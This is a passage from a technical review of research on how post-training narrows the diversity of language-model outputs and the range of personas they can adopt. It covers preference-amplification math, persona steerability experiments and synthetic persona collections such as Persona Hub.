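| Task | All replies, base → Instruct | Correct replies, base → Instruct |
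|---|---|---|
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 |

Nearly all the variety lost in the programs came from mistakes that the trained model no longer made. On tasks with exact instructions, nearly all the loss was real narrowing, because the correct replies had converged almost as much as the full set. In mathematics, somewhat more than half of the loss was real narrowing. The HumanEval comparison is the least reliable because the base model seldom wrote a working program, so its figure for correct replies comes from a small and probably easy set of problems.

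Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. Think gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was already at 93% and partly because its 16 attempts were nearly identical.

Stories and opinions have no correct answers to check against, so nobody can make this subtraction for them, although it would matter most there for personas. Some of the base model's 6.9 kinds of story may be off-topic or make no sense.

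### Answers without the reasoning

To test whether reasoning first makes Think's answers more alike, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer at once. This recovered little of the base model's diversity. Embedding distance rose from 0.091 to 0.102 on contested topics, compared with 0.408 in the base model, and from 0.199 to 0.245 for stories, compared with 0.540. Accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks, with first-try success on HumanEval dropping from 88% to 56%.

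They conclude that variety did not recover on any task when the reasoning was switched off, and that the narrowing is therefore in the model's weights and not in the format of its replies. This holds for stories and contested topics, where switching off the reasoning does little, but the claim about recovery is too strong for summarization. On all three summarization tasks the distance roughly doubled, from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts (close to the base model's 0.353), from 0.091 to 0.220 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 0.092 to 0.167 for one-sentence news summaries. The summaries also became much worse. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, a judge model preferred Think's summary to a reference summary 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it, so some of the recovered variety may just be variety in bad summaries.

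### Training data as well as method

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods but lost their variety at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the data. Think's fine-tuning set consists of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model that learns to imitate two similar teachers ends up with roughly their range. Instruct's set is about as large, but its examples come from more sources, including several generations of GPT. Think therefore had little variety left to lose by the DPO stage, while Instruct still had a good deal.

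Both lines still ended with about the same share of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%. This suggests that broader data delays the loss or makes it more gradual but does not change how much variety is lost in the end. The researchers suspect that only a different training objective would change that.

This account is plausible, but the design cannot isolate the effect of the data. The two fine-tuning sets differ in format and subject matter as well as in the number of teachers, and Instruct inherited Think's fine-tuned weights. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten. The paper's abstract states that data composition determines the collapse, but its results section mostly uses the weaker term "co-varies", which is the most that evidence from one model family at one size can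 support.

### How a small majority becomes a near certainty

Preference training can narrow the range of a model's outputs even when the data are broad. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows why, using a case with only two possible replies, A and B, where a share $p$ of raters prefers A.

The usual formula for fitting RLHF's reward model makes the probability that a rater prefers A depend on the difference between the two rewards:

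$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible solution gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Dividing A's probability by B's and putting in the reward difference gives

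$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum and colleagues state this in Proposition 3.1 as $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the reply $y$. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reply. If 60% of raters prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

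| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Only $\beta=1$ reproduces the raters' own split. An exact tie stays a tie at any $\beta$, but a slight lean can make one of two synonyms disappear. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 1% of the time, a 60% preference for A at $\beta=0.1$ would raise that to 37%.

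The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real runs may not reach. It implies that a heavier KL penalty should preserve diversity, at least when the starting model is diverse, but when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, per-prompt diversity fell further. The formula also doesn't cover all of Olmo 3's post-training. Supervised fine-tuning narrows outputs by imitation, and the reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty, so DPO is the stage where this kind of amplification should apply.

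To address this, Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts with separate weights, one for staying near the starting model and one for keeping the probabilities spread out. They tested this on a prompt for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name. Their version varied the names, genders and family relationships more, and it produced less garbled text than the DPO model did when sampled at a higher temperature.

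### What embeddings miss

Variety in names is easy to measure and fairly easy to restore. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026), a workshop paper, looks at two deeper features of stories, the type of opening and the emotional arc. Variety in both still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper criticizes the usual tests of such methods as superficial because they rely on wording and embeddings. A story about a lighthouse keeper and one about an astronaut can have very different embeddings even if both open with the weather and close with a reconciliation. The paper tentatively attributes the collapse to training that amplifies preferences implicit in the data, which would follow from the formula above if raters slightly preferred one kind of ending.

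Embeddings can also make replies look more alike than they are, and this has become the main dispute over a much-cited result. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models and reported 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. The 50 most similar replies to a prompt came from about eight different models on average. The paper leaves the cause open. Its main comparison is between models, not training stages, so it cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of shared training data.

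Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang's team used too low a baseline, the similarity of about 0.11 between replies to unrelated prompts. They instead compared pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two replies share an idea.

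Some of the effect remains. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. When a language model labelled the metaphors by content, without embeddings, 90% of the replies from 43 of the original models compared time to a river. Perhaps most people would make the same comparison, but when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to check, they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

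This objection applies less to the Olmo 3 results, because every checkpoint answered the same prompts and the base model serves as the baseline. Neither set of results includes human answers, so nobody knows whether 16 people would write 6.9 effective kinds of story or 2.6.

### Variety that nobody asked for

Karouzos and colleagues did not assign a persona to any checkpoint, and they say that statistical spread is not the same as a range of perspectives. A finished Olmo 3 model that gives 1.6 effective answers to a question about immigration might give many more if the prompts named a priest, a border guard and a refugee, or it might give the same 1.6 in three voices. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) treats the narrowing of unprompted answers and the loss of the ability to take another view on request as separate effects, neither of which implies the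 other. In its experiments, however, training towards one side of a value disagreement produced both.

A small test by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that the answer may be hard to interpret. They asked 15 finished models for metaphors on 12 topics, with and without an opening line that told the model it was a poet known for startling images and for avoiding clichés. Adding this line raised the participation ratio of the pooled replies, which counts the directions in which their embeddings vary, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The labelling model also could not classify many of the replies written as the poet, so the count of ideas is uncertain. Because the opening line also asked for originality, the persona may have contributed little to the gain in embedding variety.

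## Persona prompts tested before and after preference training

Testing whether preference training reduces persona range requires giving the same persona prompts to models with and without that training. Two teams did this early on, using models released in 2023 and 2024. Those models are far behind current ones, and neither team followed a single model through every stage of its training, so their designs and the pattern they found are more useful today than their exact numbers.

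### More reliable but narrower personas

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) built each persona from a demographic and a stance, such as a political liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. They took 60 stances from Pew Research Center surveys, 20 each on politics, race and gender, and favoured questions on which the relevant groups disagreed most. Each stance appeared in five prompts: once alone, and twice with each of two opposing demographics, with the stance first in one prompt and the demographic first in the other. Seven models each wrote 50 statements per prompt at a temperature of 1, for a total of 105,000.

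GPT-4, the judge model, compared each statement with the assigned stance and its opposite, and chose which one the statement was more likely to support. The percentage of statements that matched the assigned stance is the persona's *steerability*. Steerability measures adoption but not retention, because each statement stands alone.

People labelled 1,200 of the statements as a check, and GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 96.3% against theirs. F1 combines the share of GPT-4's matches that people confirmed with the share of people's matches that GPT-4 found. Even a poor judge can get a high F1 score when nearly everything matches. If nine statements in ten match, a judge that always answered "match" would score about 95%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.808, so GPT-4 was still a good judge. The more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues left the two models with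 only supervised fine-tuning out of this check, because those models' statements were sometimes off topic. GPT-4's accuracy is therefore unknown for the models that serve as the starting point of the comparison.

The table covers the six models built on Llama 2, with steerability averaged over the versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Semantic diversity is the mean embedding distance between statements written for the same prompt, after removing those that took the wrong stance.

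| Training | Steerability, stance alone | With a typical demographic | With an unusual demographic | Semantic diversity, 7B | Semantic diversity, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (Tulu 2) | 81.1% | 82% | 71% | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| DPO (Tulu 2) | 87.8% | 87% | 77% | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| RLHF (Llama 2-Chat) | 90.3% | 90% | 80% | 0.353 | 0.415 |

The preference-trained models adopted the requested stance more often but expressed each persona more narrowly. With DPO, diversity was 17% lower in the small model and 11% lower in the large one than with supervised fine-tuning alone. In Llama 2-Chat, it was 32% and 22% lower, respectively. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the seventh model, showed this pattern most strongly. It took the assigned stance almost every time when no demographic was attached, but its diversity was only 0.186.

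Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2 were trained on different data, so the last row compares two developers' assistants as much as two training methods. The two Tulu rows are a fairer comparison and show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Even there, some of the lost diversity may have been worthless, because the judge had to pick one of two stances. A vague or half-relevant statement from a fine-tuned model could still count as a match and add to its measured diversity.

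A contradiction classifier gave slightly different results. Its scores run from −1, when all of a persona's statements imply one another, to 1, when they all conflict. DPO lowered the small Tulu model's score from 0.046 to −0.010, but the large model's score fell only from 0.055 to 0.044, with overlapping margins of error. DPO therefore seems to have narrowed the wording or topics in the large model more than the opinions.

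All of these scores measure variety within a persona, so they cannot show whether the personas also became more alike.

### Unusual combinations and uneven gains

Some of the personas combined traits that seldom go together in the survey data, such as a liberal who wants a much larger military. On average, the seven models took the assigned stance 9.7 percentage points less often for these personas than for typical ones. The gap was 16.6 points for politics, 7.9 for race and 4.7 for gender. When a model failed, it sometimes gave the group's stereotypical view instead of the one in the prompt. Many Americans hold such mixed views. According to Liu and colleagues, 44.5% of those who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

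Preference training raised steerability for both kinds of persona but barely changed the gap between them, which was about 11 points after supervised fine-tuning and 10 in Llama 2-Chat. The pull towards the stereotype was evidently there before preference training.

The average gain also conceals large differences between stances. RLHF helped most with stances that are more common among liberals and women.

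| Stance | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex marriage is very good for society | 71.6% | 87.0% |
| Legal same-sex marriage is very bad for society | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Undocumented immigrants should have a path to citizenship | 82.0% | 92.2% |
| Border security and enforcement should come first | 84.0% | 79.8% |

Liu and colleagues also gave each model the original survey questions with no persona, to test whether models are easier to steer towards stances they already prefer. Models were easier to steer towards their preferred stance only 51.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A model's default opinions are therefore a poor guide to which opinions it can express on request.

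### Measuring movement from a baseline

A model that held the requested stance all along gets a perfect score on Liu's steerability measure. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, proposed an index that accounts for the model's starting point. They put a few statements typical of a trait, such as agreeableness, into the system prompt as principles to follow, then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Its answers yield a *profile*, a distribution over how likely the model is to answer as someone with that trait would.

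Let $p$ be the profile with no principles in the prompt and $p_k^+$ the profile after $k$ statements in favour of the trait. Let $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ be the extreme profiles, in which every answer goes one way or the other. The index for steering towards the trait is

$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p,\hat p^+) - W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A second index does the same for steering away from the trait. The top line is the distance the prompt moved the model towards the extreme, and it is negative if the model moved the wrong way.

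Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the model's capacity for steering, meaning the room between its baseline and the extreme. However, the formula divides by the full distance between the two extremes, which is the same wherever the model starts. If a single probability stands in for each profile, a model that goes from 0.9 to 1.0 scores 0.1, although it moved as far as it could, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.3. Dividing by the remaining room, $W(p,\hat p^+)$, would give scores of 1 and 0.6, reversing their order.

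With one statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them. The other assistants for which both averages are available also moved further in the negative direction. These assistants may be harder to steer in the positive direction, or they may start near the positive end of many traits and have little room to move further.

All six models in the benchmark were already fully trained assistants, so the benchmark does not show how preference training changed them. Its index would suit a comparison of checkpoints from before and after this training, but the training moves the baseline. A later checkpoint could therefore look less steerable only because it starts closer to the extreme. Also reporting what share of the remaining distance to the extreme each checkpoint moved would reveal this.

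### Individuals or noise

Neither Liu's score nor the index measures whether personas differ from one another. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied this with experiments that psychologists had already run on people. In one, participants picked the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later did so again. Researchers can therefore compare the variation in each person's choices with the variation between people.

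Suppose different people choose colours for the word "optimism" that are 40 units apart on average, on a scale of perceived difference. If each person chooses twice and the two colours are only 10 units apart, people have stable associations of their own. If the two colours are also 40 units apart, the choices show no sign of individual associations, because asking one person twice gives as much variety as asking two people. The spread across people is the same in both cases.

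Murthy and colleagues turn this comparison into a score for each word:

$$d_w = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\lvert \Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\rvert}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$S$ is the number of people, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$ is the difference between one person's two colours, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the average difference between people. Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ gives the distance from the diagonal on a graph of the two differences. The first case above scores $30/\sqrt 2$, or 21.2, and the second scores 0. Real participants averaged 15.82 over 199 words.

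The formula as printed takes the absolute gap for each person before averaging, so it can score identical people as if they differed. If identical people each flip a coin, every time, between two colours 60 units apart, half of them will choose the same colour twice and have an internal difference of 0, and the other half will have a difference of 60. The population average is 30, so everybody's gap is 30, and this population also scores 21.2. It is safer to average the internal differences first and look at the direction of the gap. In Murthy and colleagues' plot of the two quantities, people's answers fell clearly on the side where individuals vary less than the population, while the models' answers lay close to the diagonal in every setting.

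The researchers tested five pairs of models, all with seven billion parameters. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training. To simulate 150 participants, the researchers put a different short description before each question, giving a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. No model came near the human score of 15.82. Preference training lowered the score further, with a regression coefficient of −0.495, which is about 3% of the human score if the coefficient is in the same units. Both kinds of model differed much more from people than from each other.

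The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. The researchers used a Chinese restaurant process, a clustering method that estimates the number of groups from the data, to calculate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models had much lower probabilities, and preference training reduced the probability by another 0.079. Unlike people, models did not disagree more about politicians than about animals.

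Two simulated participants agreed with each other about as often as two real ones, or less often. But unlike real people, the simulated participants did not fall into groups with different concepts, which is what one would expect if most of the variation among them were random.

The Gemma pair was an exception to the general effect of preference training. At raised temperatures, the preference-trained Gemma model scored higher than its partner on the colour task, and the pair also departed from the general pattern on the similarity task. The pairs are also imperfectly matched. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr, for example, share a base model, but different developers fine-tuned them separately. Starling and Openchat are closer to a before-and-after comparison, because Starling's developers applied preference training to Openchat, but Openchat had already gone through a form of reinforcement learning.

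Some control prompts began with the first sentence of an unrelated Wikipedia article, or a scrambled version of such a sentence, instead of a persona. Both kinds raised diversity more than the personas did. Scrambled text doesn't give a model an identity, so a rise in diversity after a persona prompt does not show that the model has adopted the persona. Murthy and colleagues found that unrelated text and high temperatures mostly made the answers less coherent, and the absolute value in the formula could have made some of that noise look like individuality. A persona experiment therefore needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length, as well as a baseline with no extra text.

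### Base models that do not answer the question

Murthy's experiment tested ten models, but the only true base model, Llama 2, was excluded from both tasks because at least 70% of its answers were invalid. The same rule removed the fine-tuned Tulu model from the colour task, leaving only three complete pairs of models for colours and four for similarity.

Persona range is hard to measure in a base model because the model may not answer the question. Given the prompt "You are a nurse from Ohio. Which colour do you associate with fame?", it may continue with more questions or with a paragraph about nursing. Counting these replies as failures makes the model seem to have few personas, although it might write a convincing nurse in another format. Scoring them as answers makes irrelevant text look like diversity. Discarding them leaves a small sample that may not be typical.

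Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from fine-tuned models. Their experiment therefore cannot detect anything lost during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Olmo 3 lost most of its unprompted variety in stories and opinions.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) shows roughly how much instruction-following can distort a comparison of models before and after tuning. It tested how well 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models predicted the way groups of people had answered multiple-choice questions. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than assuming that every option is equally popular. A statistical analysis estimated that tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points by making the predicted answers less spread out, but raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, so the overall improvement hid the loss. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly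 to better instruction-following. Both figures are rough because the analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the spread of the answers and the score.

The tuned models did much better than the base models on questions with a consensus. This advantage shrank steadily as human answers became more divided, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions.

### Ways to include a base model

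The simplest remedy is to begin the prompt with *example dialogues*, in which someone answers several questions in character, and let the base model continue the pattern. This assumes that the model copies the format of the examples but not the characters' personalities. If all the example characters are cheerful and talkative, the model may make a taciturn farmer cheerful too. Repeating the test with different examples would show how much they affect the results.

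Sorensen and colleagues used a real person's earlier answers to set both the format and the persona. To avoid putting the assistants at a disadvantage, they tried each one with the base model's plain format and two chat formats and reported the best result. In free-text tasks, the assistants still gave the real answers a significantly lower probability than their base models did in 117 of 144 comparisons, and a higher one in only two. The design relies on a few answers being enough to identify a person.

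Another approach is to describe the persona in a kind of document that base models know well. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) has a language model write life stories from an open-ended prompt. It then asks each character survey questions to estimate traits such as age and income, and selects a set of characters that matches the target population. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the stories into long interviews. It reports that base models vary more in tone, moral judgement and politics than chat models, which tend towards a cautious, professional and often liberal voice. Both methods rely on the stories a model tends to write including the people the experimenter wants. A long backstory also contains far more information than a one-line description, so results from a base model given a backstory and an assistant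 given a job title are not directly comparable.

Experimenters can test a base model without having it write anything by measuring the probability it assigns to a real person's answer. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using transcripts of psychology experiments with more than 200,000 participants. Post-training lowered the fit to people's answers in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. This method penalizes a model for being too confident, even if its most probable answer is right, so the researchers also checked accuracy. They concluded that overconfidence could not be the only cause of the lower fit.

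They then placed a short interview at the top of each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and other details. The interview made almost no difference to the predictions of base models or assistants, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. So base models were better at predicting people in general, but there is no sign that they made better use of a persona. Perhaps such details are only weakly related to how someone behaves in a memory or gambling task, in which case even a model that adopted the persona perfectly would gain little from them.

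Experimenters can also question base models and assistants differently. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the options, but asked the assistants to state percentages, because assistants did much better that way. Comparing the results assumes that the two methods measure the same thing. But an assistant might correctly state that 60% of a group would choose A, yet choose A nearly every time when it plays a member of that group.

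### Later experiments

Later work returns to these questions with newer models and different designs. In the closest follow-up, Dierking and colleagues themselves trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism. At each checkpoint, they told the model to choose an answer according to one side and then the other, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

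All three models were highly steerable at first. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side on multiple-choice questions regardless of which side the prompt asked for, including on topics left out of the training. In free text, steerability declined later, and some checkpoints that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it, so a multiple-choice test alone would have exaggerated the loss.

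Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models recognized the answer that the instruction called for but refused to give it. They asked the models which of the two answers expressed the described view, and on most questions where steering had failed, the models got this wrong too. The researchers then briefly trained Llama 3.1 on such recognition questions. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its trained opinions when the prompt named no view. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may have come from practice on a similar task. Still, the model probably had not forgotten the other point of view, since brief training was enough to reverse the loss.

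These results seem to contradict Liu's, where preference training improved steerability. The training data could explain the difference. Ordinary preference training teaches a model both to follow instructions and to favour certain answers, and in Liu's experiment the first effect was larger for most stances. Dierking and colleagues began with models that already followed instructions and trained them only to favour one side, so their training could reduce steerability much more than it could improve it. The second effect may also have been larger for the stance on border security, which became harder to elicit in Llama 2-Chat.

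In Olmo 3, the effect of DPO depends on how the experimenter steers the model. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steers by changing activations instead of the prompt. In the Instruct line, its steering score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the finished model. In the Think line, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. Persona prompts might give different results, since DPO can make a model follow instructions more closely while making it harder to steer through its activations.

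*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes a related problem with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Among the public models it compares, the one trained this way had the most stable scores when the persona in the prompt changed. That stability is useful in a mathematics tutor, but it may mean that the model is ignoring the persona. The paper suggests that such training can favour a standard way of solving problems over the assigned character.

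The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) sorted advice on personal problems into five approaches, including a comforting "Healer" and a challenging "Stoic". They use "persona collapse" to mean that a model falls back on one approach when nobody has assigned it a persona, whereas other researchers use the phrase for assigned personas whose answers cluster together. According to one judge model, the share of Healer replies rose from 26.9% in the Olmo 3 base model to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.0% in the finished Instruct model. The share also rose according to two other judges, but the effective number of approaches fell only according to the first.

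Kumar and colleagues also gave the finished model labels describing the right approach to take. Without the labels, the model offered a constructive challenge in at least one of its six replies for only 7.9% of the situations that called for one. The labels raised this to 21.7% in a smaller matched set.

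## Large synthetic persona collections as test prompts

The persona experiments described so far used short lists of personas. Liu and colleagues, for example, built theirs from 60 survey stances on American politics, race and gender. Measuring how many personas a checkpoint can adopt requires a longer and more varied list, which experimenters often draw from a *persona collection*, a large set of persona descriptions usually written by a language model.

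### A billion personas from web text

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Persona Hub, the best-known collection, which was built to produce training data, not to test models. A model asked repeatedly for a maths problem tends to write similar ones. If the request names a moving-company driver, a chemist or a musician, it writes problems about fuel, reaction rates or sound waves.

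Ge and colleagues first gave a language model pieces of web text and asked it who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. The model suggested a paediatric nurse for a guideline on giving injections to children, and a gaming enthusiast for a question about favourite mobile games. The descriptions are usually one or two sentences long, with more detail when the web text is technical.

This method can miss people who are hard to find on the web, such as a child or a beggar. The researchers therefore asked the model who had a close relationship with each existing persona. For the nurse, it described a chronically ill child, a colleague and a sales representative for medical supplies. They repeated this step six times, based on the theory that six steps of acquaintance connect any two people.

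They then removed near-duplicates, first dropping descriptions that shared almost all their words with another, then those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another's. After further filtering, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

The first public release contained only 200,000 of these personas, or about one in 5,000. In February 2025 the team added 370 million "expert personas" with unusual skills. Almost all the public personas are therefore experts of some kind, unless the experimenter uses only the first release.

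A similarity limit of 0.9 is also lenient. Ge and colleagues suggest a limit as low as 0.5 for users who need fewer but more varied personas. Moon and colleagues found that the descriptions of 997 personas drawn from Persona Hub had a Vendi Score of 10.4. The descriptions clearly vary far less than their number suggests, but the score alone cannot establish Moon and colleagues' conclusion that the pool holds about ten distinct personas.

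### Later collections

Later collections are meant to be more realistic, more detailed or larger. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas bases its regional populations on census and administrative data, so that age, place and other traits occur together about as often as they do in real life. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from people's social media posts, to avoid the demographic bias and inconsistent life stories of purely synthetic ones.

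*DeepPersona* (2025) criticizes existing personas as shallow. Its method collects hundreds of human attributes from real conversations with ChatGPT, then fills them in step by step for each persona. Each persona comes to about a megabyte of text, roughly the length of two novels. The paper reports 32% higher coverage of attributes and 44% more distinctive profiles. On a Big Five personality test, its simulated citizens of various countries were 17% closer to real data than those a language model simulated without such profiles.

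*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection, with 8.3 billion records, about as many as there are people. Each record lists values for up to 1,290 attributes, such as age bracket or tolerance for risk. A program generated most of the records by sampling the attributes in order and ruling out impossible combinations, such as a native English speaker who knows no English. Others come from biographies, product reviews, surveys and similar sources. The public release has about a million records, 599,847 of them based on real people.

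Sampling another record takes very little compute, so the figure of 8.3 billion does not measure how many characters a model can play. Li and colleagues tested that on a much smaller scale. In 400 controlled trials covering ten behavioural attributes, the model expressed the assigned behaviour, or correctly suppressed it, 366 times (91.5%). This is good evidence that current models can adopt one trait at a time. It would be stronger with separate figures for expression and suppression, because a model that never showed a behaviour would pass every trial in which the behaviour was supposed to be absent. The trials also do not test whether two personas with many different attributes behave differently.

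### Varied descriptions and varied replies

Persona range depends on a checkpoint's replies, not on the size or variety of the prompt collection, because a checkpoint can give much the same answer to a thousand different persona descriptions.

Ge and colleagues checked whether variety in the personas carries over to what a model writes. They took pairs of personas with a known similarity, had a model write a maths problem for each persona at a temperature of 0, and compared the problems. Even when two personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. The problems became more alike when the prompt also specified finance and probability. The researchers concluded that Persona Hub could keep synthetic data diverse even at a scale of a billion. That may be true of maths problems, which take their setting from the persona description, but a model can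 write a problem about a chemist's beaker without taking on a chemist's voice or opinions.

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether detailed persona descriptions help. They took 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from Persona Hub, and cut each persona down to its first clause to make a coarse version. For example, "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". They had models answer with the detailed persona, the coarse one or none. In some runs, the prompt also set a word limit based on the length of a human reply to the same prompt.

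They used five measures. The compression ratio is how many times smaller the text becomes when compressed, and is higher for repetitive text. A second version compresses the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, which picks up repeated sentence patterns. The other three are the variety of word sequences, the repetition of long phrases across replies, and the average similarity of replies according to a language model's embeddings. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3, the larger of the two main models. Higher values are better only for the variety of word sequences.

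| Condition | Compression | Sentence patterns | Word sequences | Repeated phrases | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Coarse persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Detailed persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Human writers | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Kambhatla and colleagues concluded that personas make the wording more varied but that adding detail to them makes no noticeable difference. Their results mostly support this. Detail helped on three of the five measures, but coarse personas alone produced between two thirds and four fifths of the gain on those three. A word limit with no persona did about as well as a detailed persona on the first two measures and better on the rest. Personas did not change the similarity score, the only one of the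 five measures intended to capture meaning. With Llama 3.3 70B, personas reduced repeated sentence patterns but increased repeated phrases, from 1.89 to 2.50 with detailed personas.

However, the design makes it hard to detect any effect of personas. Each score covers 100 replies to 100 different prompts, with one persona assigned to each, so much of the variety comes from the prompts. In the comparison that comes closest to removing that variety, coarse and detailed personas replied to the same prompts, and their replies had an average similarity of 0.79. This suggests the details changed little, but it is hard to say how little without knowing how similar two replies from the same persona would be. The similarity was higher for longer prompts, probably because detailed instructions leave less room for a persona to affect the reply.

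In an earlier experiment, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) similarly found that random personas, or ones based on Myers-Briggs personality types, widened the coverage of a model's responses as much as demographic personas did. If the aim is only to get more varied replies, how accurate the persona descriptions are may not matter much.

Moon and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing five personas and found that sets with more varied descriptions tended to produce more varied replies. The correlation was 0.40 (90% interval −0.19 to 0.78) for a task about unusual uses of everyday objects and 0.55 for open-ended questions. More varied descriptions probably help, but measuring their variety is a poor substitute for measuring the replies.

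### Evolving a persona generator

Adding personas from the same source mostly adds more of the same kinds of people, and comparisons with survey respondents have found that it does not widen a simulated population. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the source instead. They aimed for what they call *support coverage*, which means including every attitude a person might hold, however rare. This differs from matching the real population, because a sample can match it closely and still leave out the one user in a thousand who behaves strangely.

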